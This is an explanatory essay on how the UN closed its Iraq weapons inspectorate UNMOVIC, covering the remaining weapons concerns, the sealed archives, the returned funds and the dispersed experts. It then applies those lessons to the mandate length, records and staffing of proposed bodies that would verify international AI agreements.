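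Britain's ambassador, Emyr Jones Parry, insisted that the Council was "not closing the file" on Iraqi weapons, only changing its approach. In practice, the new approach relied on Iraq to report on itself. Khalilzad went further than the resolution, saying there was no longer reason to believe that significant quantities of Saddam-era weapons remained undiscovered.

Fourteen members voted for the resolution, none voted against, and Russia abstained. Churkin explained that UNMOVIC had not certified the closing of the file, and that the fate of missiles, monitored sites and dual-use equipment was still unclear. He also said that the text reflected some of Russia's points, but not fully enough.

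Russia could have kept UNMOVIC open with a veto. It probably had little to gain from one by 2007, because the sanctions that had made certification important were gone and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom would help UNMOVIC certify Iraq. A veto would also have meant opposing the wishes of an elected Iraqi government and continuing to spend its money. Abstaining let Russia record its objection without taking responsibility for closing UNMOVIC or for keeping it open.

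### What Perricos said was still unknown

Perricos had reviewed the old list of unresolved issues to see which ones still mattered. He judged each partly by whether the item could still work, since an old chemical agent might have decayed and an abandoned missile might no longer fly. He gave the College of Commissioners his assessment in May and described the following concerns to the Council:

| Item | What UNMOVIC knew in June 2007 |
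|---|---|
| Al Samoud 2 missiles | Iraq had not destroyed 25 known missiles by mid-March 2003 |
| SA-2 engines | 326 unaccounted for |
| Dual-use equipment | More than 7,900 items at known sites in March 2003, almost all now untraced |
| Muthanna, Iraq's main chemical weapons plant | Intruders had broken into sealed bunkers that still held chemical munitions |
| Anthrax dumped in Baghdad in 1991 | Unclear whether the Iraqis had killed the bacteria first |
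| Technical knowledge | Scientists were still in Iraq, and written production instructions might be too |

Arms Control Today's *Security Council Ends UNMOVIC* put the number of missing engines at more than 350, perhaps by adding the 25 missiles to the 326 loose engines. Perricos had used the figure of 326 since at least March 2005, although some of those engines had presumably gone for scrap.

The missiles and engines were the least worrying items on the list, because they were large and four years of looting and neglect had probably ruined many of them. The dual-use items were industrial machines, though their number makes them sound more alarming. Whoever took them most likely wanted them for ordinary work or for their metal, but UNMOVIC was concerned that nobody could check.

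Muthanna was more dangerous. Iraq and UNSCOM had sealed the bunkers in 1994, and Iraq had agreed to keep the buildings secure. The Survey Group later found that people had broken in and removed some equipment and materials, and it detected traces of chemical agents inside. UNMOVIC no longer knew what was there. The anthrax was a similar but smaller risk. Perricos thought somebody might be able to recover the strain from the soil and grow it again. The Survey Group had answered the question about stockpiles, but it had also alerted UNMOVIC to both of these risks.

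Khalilzad was talking about large stocks of weapons, while Perricos was mostly talking about equipment, residues and knowledge that an armed group might use, so they did not really contradict each other. Perricos said that the open issues could not be resolved "under the present circumstances". Iraq was then in a civil war, and keeping UNMOVIC open would not have made Muthanna any safer for inspectors to visit.

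### Whether Iraq joined the treaties

After the closure, the IAEA could still check Iraq's declared nuclear material, but no inspectorate covered Iraqi missiles or biological research. Iraq was already a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. A British official confirmed to Arms Control Today in August 2007 that the old restrictions remained, including the 150-kilometre limit on missiles.

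Iraq reported to the Council by letter on 29 May 2008, a month before the one-year period ended. According to Security Council Report's *Iraq (UNMOVIC)* (2008), Iraq described its arrangements to join the OPCW and to sign the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider rights to look for undeclared nuclear work.

Iraq kept both promises, though slowly. It signed the Additional Protocol in October 2008, began applying it provisionally in February 2010 and brought it fully into force in October 2012. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2009, about a year and a half after the Council closed UNMOVIC. In December 2010 the Council ended the special weapons restrictions it imposed on Iraq in 1991, including the missile limit.

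When Iraq joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW also became responsible for verifying what Iraq did about Muthanna. Iraq declared the bunkers, but securing them took years, and Islamic State captured the site in June 2014. In March 2018 the OPCW announced that Iraq had finished destroying the remnants of its chemical weapons, almost 11 years after Perricos told the Council he no longer knew what the bunkers contained.

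## What happened to the archives, the money and the experts

In Resolution 1762, adopted in June 2007, the Security Council told Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon to put UNMOVIC's files under strict control and return its leftover money to Iraq. The files, held in New York, probably contained the best surviving account of what inspectors had sealed inside the Muthanna bunkers. The Council gave him no instructions about the people who knew how to use the files. UNMOVIC's remaining staff spent eight months closing the commission, which officially shut on 29 February 2008.

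### The files and the property

Ban's final report to the Council, dated 9 June 2008, listed more than 1,200 boxes, about 8,500 folders and 400 gigabytes of mapping data. The collection goes back to 1991 because UNMOVIC inherited UNSCOM's archives.

Security Council Report describes several kinds of sensitive material in UNMOVIC's archives. Iraq's declarations, its purchasing documents and the inspectors' reports could help someone make weapons. Governments had confidentially provided intelligence, overhead images and notices of exports to Iraq. The files also name the people, companies and countries that had supplied Iraq's programmes.

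Secrecy is easiest to justify for technical records, because instructions for growing anthrax do not go out of date. A supplier's name would not help anyone make a weapon, and some governments were probably glad to keep such names secret. But companies are more willing to tell inspectors what they sold if they expect confidentiality, and future inspectors would also need their cooperation.

The staff destroyed old videotapes from the monitoring cameras in Iraqi factories. These years of footage of machines at work probably had little value for most purposes, but nobody can now use them to settle a question about a particular plant.

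The Arms Control Association noted that UNMOVIC also owned field equipment and other objects, including missile engines. The Council wanted Iraq to have everything that was neither useful for weapons nor subject to export controls. Ban was to consult whoever had sold or donated the rest. By June 2008 the UN had returned some of the harmless property to Iraq.

### The packages in the New York office

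During the sorting in August 2007, staff found packages from Iraq with hazard labels, and a record identified one item as phosgene, a choking gas that armies used in the First World War. The news became public on 30 August. According to Security Council Report's *October 2007 Monthly Forecast* (2007), later information suggested that the first fears had been exaggerated, but Ban still appointed a fact-finding panel on 10 September.

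According to the forecast, UNMOVIC had apparently removed the material from Iraq in 1996. UNMOVIC did not exist then, so UNSCOM must have removed it. The packages had therefore sat in New York for about 11 years and passed from one commission to the other, apparently without anyone dealing with them. This was embarrassing because the commissions had spent those years asking Iraq to account for missing chemicals.

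It also gave the Council reason to worry about storage, and in November the Council asked for a briefing on how the UN would physically protect the archives. By the following June the UN had strengthened the outer perimeter of the archive building and was still creating a secure area inside for UNMOVIC's files.

### Sealed until 2038 and 2068

In September 2007 Ban asked the UN Security Council how long he should seal most of the archive. The Council's reply, *Letter dated 21 November 2007 from the President of the Security Council* (2007), suggested 30 years for "confidential" and 60 years for "strictly confidential" information. Both periods run from 1 March 2008, regardless of a document's age.

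UN Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions* says records typically open to the public after 20 years, except for strictly confidential ones. The UN normally counts from the date a document was written.

| Records | Earliest opening | An UNSCOM paper from 1991 would then be |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UN records | 20 years after their creation | 20 years old |
| UNMOVIC archive, confidential | March 2038 | About 47 years old |
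| UNMOVIC archive, strictly confidential | March 2068 | About 77 years old |

An inspector who was 35 when the teams left Iraq will be 70 in 2038 and 100 in 2068. Almost none of the people who wrote the most sensitive files will be alive to explain them when those files become available.

The files will not open automatically when the period ends. The Secretary-General will review the information then and every five years afterwards, and must consult any government that provided it in confidence. He may then recommend its release to the Council under a non-objection procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a member objects. Any of the 15 members can therefore block a release, including the ten elected members, who have no veto in an ordinary vote.

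The Council allowed governments and international organisations earlier access case by case, naming the IAEA, the OPCW and the UN Environment Programme as examples of such organisations. The letter does not provide for earlier access by historians or journalists.

If, in 2010, the OPCW had wanted the UN's records of what was in the Muthanna bunkers, it would have explained why to a committee of three people, who would have sent a recommendation to the Council. The OPCW would have received the records if no Council member objected. The Council had proposed an ad hoc committee whose members it would approve. In his final report, Ban instead described a standing committee of senior officials, one each from the UN's disarmament, legal and political departments. These officials would not necessarily have known much about nerve agents, but the disarmament official could presumably have asked colleagues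 who did.

No request for early access, granted or refused, appears to have become public. Someone may have asked privately, since neither the applicant nor the Council would have had much reason to announce the request. Early access was also less necessary than it seems, because UNMOVIC had already given Iraq extensive information for its chemical weapons declaration in 2006, and governments that had shared intelligence with UNMOVIC presumably still had their own copies.

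The UN issued a Secretary-General's bulletin, its usual form for internal rules, on UNMOVIC's records and archives. The bulletin is dated 1 August 2009, 25 months after the mandate ended, according to a UN list of such rules (United Nations, 2010). The UN was somewhat faster with the files of the joint investigation of chemical attacks in Syria, whose mandate ended in November 2017. It issued the bulletin on those files, *Records and archives of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (United Nations, 2019), 17 months later.

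### What outsiders can read

On 27 June 2007, two days before the Council's vote, UNMOVIC published a compendium of Iraq's banned weapons programmes. It is more than 1,000 pages long and includes the commission's observations on how UN inspections had worked and what a future inspectorate could learn from them.

UNMOVIC removed sensitive information from the compendium before publishing it. Perricos told the Council that the same principles would govern how the archives were classified. The compendium therefore probably leaves out the kinds of material that are sensitive in the archives, namely technical details, information that governments gave in confidence, and the names of suppliers.

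The compendium sets out UNMOVIC's history of the programmes, but readers cannot check it against the inspection reports. For example, UNMOVIC did not name its source for the extra 7,000 litres in the anthrax estimate. If the source was a government, the original report is presumably in the sealed files, and outsiders cannot expect to see it before 2038. UNMOVIC had the same difficulty with the Iraq Survey Group's conclusions, because it could not see the evidence behind them.

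Sealing the files was still better than destroying them, because the OPCW or another body can ask to see them and they could one day be used to correct the published history. In October 2007, Security Council Report listed the possible destruction of some records as a sensitive question.

UNMOVIC's less sensitive records can also be hard to find. The UN Archives' *Archives of Field Missions* lists dozens of collections with finding aids, or guides to their contents. It includes the records of the military observers who monitored the Iraq-Kuwait border from 1991 to 2003, but not those of UNSCOM or UNMOVIC. Guides to the two commissions' files may exist elsewhere.

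The UN's New York reading room closed on 1 June 2026 for a move and will not reopen before 2028, according to UN Archives' *Public Reference Services*. Until then the archivists will give priority to UN staff and diplomats.

Kofi Annan's papers are a more promising source. UN archivists reviewed them for release when he left office, digitised all of them and put the vast majority online. Blix reported to the Council through Annan, so these papers may contain letters about UNMOVIC that researchers would otherwise have to wait for.

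The electronic files could deteriorate or become unreadable before the archive opens. *Records and Archives Management in the United Nations* (Biraud, 2013), a review for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, an oversight body, found that UN offices rarely compiled inventories of their digital records and that poor management put the records' security and authenticity at risk. The review covered the whole UN, and UNMOVIC's archive was probably in better order than most because specialists had the money to prepare it and spent months doing so. Even so, someone will have to keep 400 gigabytes of mapping data readable for at least 30 years, through many changes of software, while very few people are allowed to open it.

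### The last of Iraq's money

The UN kept back $12 million from UNMOVIC's account for outstanding bills, archiving and the disposal of property. By November 2007 it had sent $25.1 million to the Development Fund for Iraq. The Council had set up the fund in 2003, and it also received the money left over from oil-for-food.

UN auditors reported that $65 million went from the inspection account to that fund over 2006 and 2007. Subtracting the $25.1 million leaves about $40 million, which matches the amount Iraq had requested in November 2006 for its diplomatic buildings.

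The $12 million for the eight-month closure was slightly more than UNMOVIC had spent in the whole of 2006, though some of it was for bills that UNMOVIC already owed. The Council urged Ban to transfer anything left over to Iraq without delay and asked him for monthly updates on the closure. Security Council Report notes that he did not provide the updates, although he promised in his final report to transfer the remaining money.

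UNMOVIC was much easier to close than the rest of oil-for-food. At the end of 2007, four years after that programme stopped, the UN still had 210 letters of credit outstanding, worth about $656 million. These were bank guarantees to pay for goods that Iraq had ordered, and the UN could not release the money behind them until Iraq confirmed a delivery or somebody cancelled the order. The auditors blamed much of the delay on Iraq's government, which was slow to issue the confirmation documents.

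### The staff and the roster

UNMOVIC's professional staff at headquarters fell from 34 at the end of 2006 to 15 in September 2007 and 12 in February 2008. All staff contracts ended on 29 February, except those of three support staff who stayed three more months to handle remaining business.

The Council did not decide until late November how long to seal the files, which left the specialists about three months to finish the job under the agreed rules. After February, the UN had the files but no longer had any UNMOVIC staff who could say which folder explained a particular discrepancy. The officials on the access committee would have had to find a former inspector or work it out themselves.

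The roster of specialists was even easier to abandon, because its members had no contracts between assignments. The UN only had to stop training them and keeping in touch. A roster loses its value within a few years if nobody maintains it, because people retire, change jobs and fall behind on new equipment. UNMOVIC had kept running training courses to prevent this.

### Proposals for a permanent unit

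Trevor Findlay, an Australian specialist in verification, had argued in papers published in 2004 and 2005 that the UN should preserve UNMOVIC's abilities in a permanent body. In 2006 an international commission on weapons of mass destruction, which Blix chaired, made the more modest proposal that the Council have a small technical unit to give advice and, when asked, organise inspections using a roster of trained experts.

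The best argument for such a unit was that no existing agency inspected biological weapons or missiles, and UNMOVIC had specialists in both. UNMOVIC's slow start had also shown how long it takes to build a new inspectorate.

Cost was a weak argument against a unit of 12. At UNMOVIC's 2006 rate of roughly $320,000 for each professional at headquarters, including offices, travel and training, the unit would have cost about $4 million a year.

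Funding a permanent unit was a harder problem. Iraq's oil had paid for UNMOVIC, and no other country was going to volunteer to take over. The money would have had to come from the regular UN budget, which the General Assembly approves. Most Assembly members have no say in the Security Council's decisions, and some had reason to be wary of paying for inspectors the Council might later send to their own countries.

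The Council disagreed about how to keep UNMOVIC's expertise and could not settle even on a simple roster of experts, according to Security Council Report. Resolution 1762 left the matter out. The United States and Britain wrote that resolution to end a long argument about Iraq, and they probably had little interest in a successor body, because Russia could have asked it for the final report it wanted.

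Ban raised the matter again in his final report, writing that the international community could benefit from practical ways to preserve UNMOVIC's experience. The last of its specialists had left more than three months earlier.

### Where the experts reappeared

The UN already had another list of experts. Since the late 1980s the Secretary-General has had the power to investigate reports of chemical or biological weapons use, and the UN's disarmament office maintains a roster of specialists and laboratories for these investigations. Former UNMOVIC inspectors could join the roster, but only if their governments nominated them.

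That roster is a limited substitute for UNMOVIC's. It is for investigating alleged attacks, so it does not cover missiles or allow anyone to search a country for hidden stocks. It also gives governments back some of the influence over selection that Blix had tried to reduce. He too had accepted government nominees, but he decided whom to hire.

Its first large test came in Syria. In March 2013 Ban chose Åke Sellström, a Swedish scientist who had been a chief inspector at UNSCOM and had later worked with UNMOVIC, to investigate reports of chemical attacks there. Sellström's team waited months for the Syrian government's permission and reached Damascus on 18 August. Three days later, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit suburbs of the city. The inspectors interviewed survivors, took samples and examined the remains of rockets. On 16 September Ban gave the Council their report, which confirmed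 that sarin had been used. Their mandate did not allow them to say who had used it.

Sellström's appointment shows that experience from Iraq was still useful and that the UN could find a leader who had it. His team is weaker evidence that the UN could manage without UNMOVIC, because most members came from the OPCW and the rest from the World Health Organization. The OPCW already employed trained inspectors and had a network of laboratories ready to analyse the samples. A team investigating a secret biological weapons factory would have had no comparable agency to supply staff and laboratories.

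### The nuclear inspectors

The vote that closed UNMOVIC also ended the mandate of the IAEA's Iraq office, but the agency continued its safeguards work in Iraq and still had a use for the nuclear files. The Council's instructions on archives applied only to UNMOVIC, so these files presumably stayed in Vienna under the IAEA's own confidentiality rules, which would have let its inspectors consult them without asking a committee or the Council.

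Some of the IAEA's Iraq staff also stayed at the agency. Jacques Baute, who led its Iraq office during the inspections of 2002 and 2003, went on to direct the division that manages information for its safeguards inspectors. His career does not show that the agency kept the whole team, and many of those who inspected Iraq in 2003 would have left by 2010 anyway, because the agency normally limits professional staff to about seven years. But their colleagues in Vienna were still inspecting nuclear sites and could learn from them before they left, while UNMOVIC's last 12 professionals had no successors to train.

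## What a short mandate would cost a body that verifies AI agreements

Governments have not created an international body with the right to inspect AI companies or their data centres. Several people have drafted plans for one, and any such plan has to specify how long the inspectors would stay. UNMOVIC's mandate had no end date. But UN inspections in Iraq stopped in 1998, restarted in 2002 and stopped again in 2003, and a series of short mandates could cause similar interruptions each time one expired.

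### What the inspectors would check

AI models gain their abilities through training, in which large numbers of specialised chips adjust a model's internal settings over weeks or months. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, so most verification plans start with them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers three main tasks: locating the chips, checking that their owners are not using them for a large training run, and confirming that the results of model tests are authentic.

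Some of the methods come from nuclear inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors compare data centres with their building plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, to check for hidden rooms full of chips. It also suggests cameras, suppliers' documents and searches for undeclared sites. It warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small sites, which would make some of these checks less useful.

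The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI, has published the most detailed plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. A new technical body would coordinate the checks and could test the models.

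For medium-sized training runs, inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to be present and give written approval. UNMOVIC tried to loosen inspectors' ties to their governments by hiring them on UN contracts, but this plan relies on those ties because neither government is likely to trust inspectors other than its own.

No body that verifies AI agreements exists yet. Accascina pointed out in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (2026) that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine an AI laboratory's work. On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards and "enable verification", according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Hallas noted in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (2026) that the idea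 echoed a proposal by the AI company Anthropic. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the call. The next day, President Trump rejected international regulation of AI at the UN General Assembly, according to Digital Journal's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

For now, British and American government institutes test new models under voluntary agreements with the companies. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this and OpenAI promised to match it, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Such evaluators could learn a great deal, but a company could ask them to leave because their access would be voluntary.

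### How long the plans would last

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement with no end date and a review conference every three years. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes a fixed five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out when it would be safe to relax the limits. If the parties could not agree on its conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

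Past arms-control treaties have used both approaches, and neither has reliably kept a treaty alive:

| Treaty | Duration | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first | Extended indefinitely in 1995; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Unlimited, but with inspections for only 13 years | The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations |
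| New START (2010) | 10 years, plus up to five more | Extended once; Russia suspended its participation before the treaty expired |

The 1987 treaty is the most relevant because it banned missiles indefinitely but allowed inspections only until 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Inspectors might not have caught this, since they mostly visited declared sites, but without them the two governments had one fewer way to settle the dispute.

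### Paying for the start-up again

UNMOVIC took months to build up its roster and left Iraq before it had a working camera network. A new AI inspectorate would also have to hire people and negotiate access to companies that guard their code closely. Scher and colleagues would give governments 120 days to find their larger chip clusters, move them to declared facilities and submit a register. They think governments could locate the largest data centres within days or weeks but could take longer to move the chips, because some countries might first have to build more space.

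The equipment could take even longer. Inspectors would initially need physical access to the chips, because today's chips have few security features that would allow reliable remote monitoring. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that suitable features would take two to five years to develop, and they hope that engineers could then refit existing chips in one or two years. A body with a three-year mandate might close before its best equipment was ready, and suppliers would have little reason to develop equipment for a customer that would soon close.

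UNMOVIC's slow start did little harm, because Iraq was refusing entry anyway. An AI body could also start faster than UNMOVIC by borrowing test methods from the British and American institutes. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-backed testing body in July 2026 and wanted it working by the end of the year. But companies would at first hand over their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, which is much quicker to arrange than counting a rival state's chips.

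### Losing track of the chips

After four years away from Iraq, UN inspectors had to spend much of their time bringing old records up to date. A register of AI chips would go out of date faster. Finke cites one frontier data centre that took only about four months to build, and the fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt site is 12 months. A short gap between inspectorates could therefore be long enough to build a site that no inspector had seen. Scher and colleagues propose that governments update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

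A gap would also weaken the check for hidden rooms. Inspectors can see how a data centre fits together while it is being built, but a successor body that arrives after completion has to rely on the plans and whatever is still visible.

A list of chips would be easier to rebuild than a list of Iraqi factory equipment. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into them. The two companies' sales and production records could fill many of the gaps. Intelligence agencies could probably also find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-class chips, but it is unclear whether they could find those with 1,000.

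A new inspector can count the chips in a building but may have no way to tell what they were used for a year earlier. If someone trained a banned model while nobody was checking, the model would be a file that its owner could copy and store almost anywhere, so it would be even easier to hide than the seed stocks that UNMOVIC missed.

### Records nobody can use

The UN sealed UNMOVIC's files until at least 2038 and did not keep the specialists who understood them. An AI inspectorate would collect equally sensitive material. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, its staff could see the code and data for every monitored training run and ask for copies of the finished models. They would also have a list of every large chip cluster, which would be useful to a spy or saboteur. If the body closed, companies and governments would probably want it to destroy or lock away much of this material. The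 plan's article on withdrawal and duration covers what would happen to a departing country's chips but does not mention records.

Sealing the files for 30 years would make some AI records nearly useless. People typically use AI chips for a few years, so a list of chips from 2027 would not help anyone inspect data centres in 2057. Unlike instructions for growing anthrax, most details of how companies train models in 2027 will probably be obsolete well before then, although a powerful model itself could still be dangerous.

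AI tests become outdated even faster. In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best AI model solved about 5 percent of them. By September 2026 a model had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the set saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models. This took about 14 months, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

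This makes old test questions less valuable to a successor than UNMOVIC's site records would have been. But it also forces an inspectorate to keep writing new tests, which is easier for staff who know how models beat the old ones. If a body spent its first year hiring, the tests it had planned to use might already be too easy by the end of that year.

Records can also become hard to use even when a body stays open. The US government's AI testing centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed, and Congress began asking why in August 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre presumably still has the results, but outside researchers cannot build on them.

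### Inspectors the companies want to hire

UNSCOM lost most of its professional staff after its work in Iraq stopped. An AI inspectorate could lose staff even while its work continued, because they could leave to work for the companies they inspected. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the most advanced AI research, and the inspectorate would recruit partly from that group.

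The US testing centre shows how unstable staffing can be even at a body with no end date. ABC News reported that the centre hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of the centre's parent institute took over temporarily. The government also renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

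In October the White House was planning to have three of the centre's senior officials report to two presidential advisers, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. One of those advisers, Sean Cairncross, lost his job in November, as Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reported. Critics of the change told ABC News they feared political interference in the centre's findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring more money.

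The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. At UNMOVIC's 2006 cost of roughly $320,000 for each professional at headquarters, that would pay for about 31 people, before allowing for two decades of inflation or the salaries that AI companies offer. The British government also changed its institute's mandate in February 2025, when it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. But the institute was still testing leading models in 2026.

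Someone inspecting AI companies on a three-year contract might hope to work for one of them afterwards, and so have a reason not to upset it. UNMOVIC did not have this problem in Iraq, because Saddam Hussein's government was not trying to hire its inspectors. An AI inspectorate could ban its staff from taking such jobs for a year or two after leaving, but this would put off some of the best applicants. It would not want to stop all movement between the companies and the inspectorate, because people who had recently worked at an AI company would know its current methods much better than someone who had spent ten years as an inspector.

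### Waiting for the inspectors to leave

Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years, so an open-ended mandate does not prevent stalling. A fixed closing date would still make stalling easier, because the inspected party would know how long it had to wait.

In Finke's account, AI developers who were confident that an agreement would lapse could spend its final years preparing for larger training runs. Lobbyists would also know from the deadline when to press governments not to renew it. Much of the preparation would be legal if the agreement limited only training. If a large data centre took 12 months to build, a company could start building one at the end of the second year of a three-year mandate and begin training on the day the inspectors left.

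Companies would probably not hoard chips for the full three years, because chips lose their value too quickly. But a company could wait without falling behind its rivals if the same limits applied to all of them.

A short notice period for withdrawal creates a similar problem. Finke chose four months because a country outside the agreement could build a frontier data centre in that time, and members would need to be free to respond. But this would leave inspectors only four months to establish what a departing member had. The 12 months in the plan by Scher and colleagues would give inspectors three times as long, though a government that felt threatened might not wait that long.

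### A worked example

Suppose that an inspectorate has a three-year mandate, needs 15 months to set up, and costs $80 million a year, including during set-up. The set-up time is a reasonable assumption, since UNMOVIC's roster had still not passed 120 people about 14 months after the Council created it. The annual cost is roughly the budget of the British institute. The table compares four such bodies in a row with one body that lasts 12 years.

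| Arrangement | Months of inspection in 12 years | Share of the time | Cost per month of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standing body | 129 | 90% | $7.4 million |
| Four bodies, each starting afresh | 84 | 58% | $11.4 million |
| Four bodies, with set-up time halved after the first | 106.5 | 74% | $9 million |
| Four bodies, each starting afresh and losing its last six months as staff leave | 60 | 42% | $16 million |

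Each three-year body spends 15 of its 36 months on set-up, which leaves 21 for inspection. Four of them provide 84 months of inspection over 12 years, while the standing body sets up only once and provides 129. The short mandates therefore lose 45 months of inspection, even with no gap between bodies. Successors that could set up in half the time would halve that loss.

The example favours the standing body by assuming that it always has access. UNMOVIC, a standing body, carried out inspections for only 4 percent of its legal existence, so access can matter far more than the length of the mandate. The example also assumes that governments replace each short-lived body instead of renewing it, but the UN panel on North Korea lasted about 15 years through repeated renewals.

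### The case for an end date

Governments will more easily accept inspectors who are due to leave. This matters a great deal when the US president rejects international regulation altogether, because even 21 months of inspection every three years is better than a permanent body that nobody joins. A temporary arrangement can also become permanent, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did in 1995.

An end date also forces governments to review rules that may be out of date. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* portrays political institutions as very slow to respond to AI. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for three years, a developer would need only 1/27 of the computing to reach the same ability, and a limit on the size of training runs would be much less effective. Scher and colleagues'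 plan restricts AI research partly to slow this trend, but they still expect inspectors will have to revise the limits.

A permanent body might also serve the wrong people. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse a system that tracks AI chips and researchers, although they think uncontrolled AI development poses a greater danger of authoritarian rule. Fist, Khan and colleagues warn in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* against creating regulators that might concentrate power in a few companies. A permanent body can also outlast its purpose, as UNMOVIC did when the threat of a single veto kept it open.

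These are good reasons for regular reviews, but not all of them require closing the inspectorate. Governments can update a limit on training runs without dismissing the inspectors. Finke recommends a fixed term but rates time limits poorly as a measure of whether AI has become safer, because a date can arrive whether or not the risk has fallen. The main advantages of time limits are that everyone can tell when they have expired and that many earlier treaties used them.

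### What would reduce the cost

A long mandate with frequent reviews would be the most effective remedy, because it would avoid most of the repeated set-up and give companies no nearby expiry date to wait for. Drafters could also give the training limits and the inspectorate separate expiry dates, so that inspectors would keep their access and records while governments argued over new limits.

An inspectorate with a long mandate can still be vulnerable. In the plan by Scher and colleagues, a council initially made up of the United States and China would have to agree unanimously on the inspectorate's budget and on its director, who would be appointed for four years at a time. Either government could therefore deprive the body of money or a director without withdrawing from the agreement, which would have no end date. Drafters could avoid this by continuing the previous year's budget automatically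 until the council agreed on a new one, and by letting a deputy run the body until the council appointed a director.

Naming a successor to take over the records would be much cheaper. UNMOVIC inherited UNSCOM's archives, but no inspectorate inherited UNMOVIC's. An AI agreement could also set different rules for different records, giving the successor the chip register immediately and returning code and models to the companies. It would be hard to find a successor that every party trusts. China would be unlikely to accept a US or British government institute, and no international AI inspectorate exists.

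Experts would be harder to pass on than files. An existing organisation could host a roster of trained specialists, as the UN's disarmament office does for investigations of chemical and biological attacks, and pay them a retainer between assignments. Many of the people on an AI roster would work for AI companies, so the host would have to keep them off inspections of their employers and rival companies. The host would also need to be more stable than the US testing centre was in 2026.

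Governments can do some of this before they reach an agreement. Fist and colleagues recommend that the United States improve its ability to understand advanced AI and speed up work on verification technology. Both steps would shorten the set-up time for any future inspectorate, whatever its mandate, and neither requires China or anyone else to sign first.

Funding is the last weak point. Hassabis's testing body would depend on money from the AI companies it tested, although TechCentral reported that independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. The US centre depends on one government for money, and the plan by Scher and colleagues would at first depend on two. If many countries contributed, each would have less power to close the inspectorate by refusing to pay.

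A reserve would also help, provided it was smaller than UNMOVIC's, which was so large that governments had little reason to review the commission's costs. An AI inspectorate with two years' costs in reserve, or $160 million in the worked example, could survive a budget dispute but would still have to justify itself before the money ran out.
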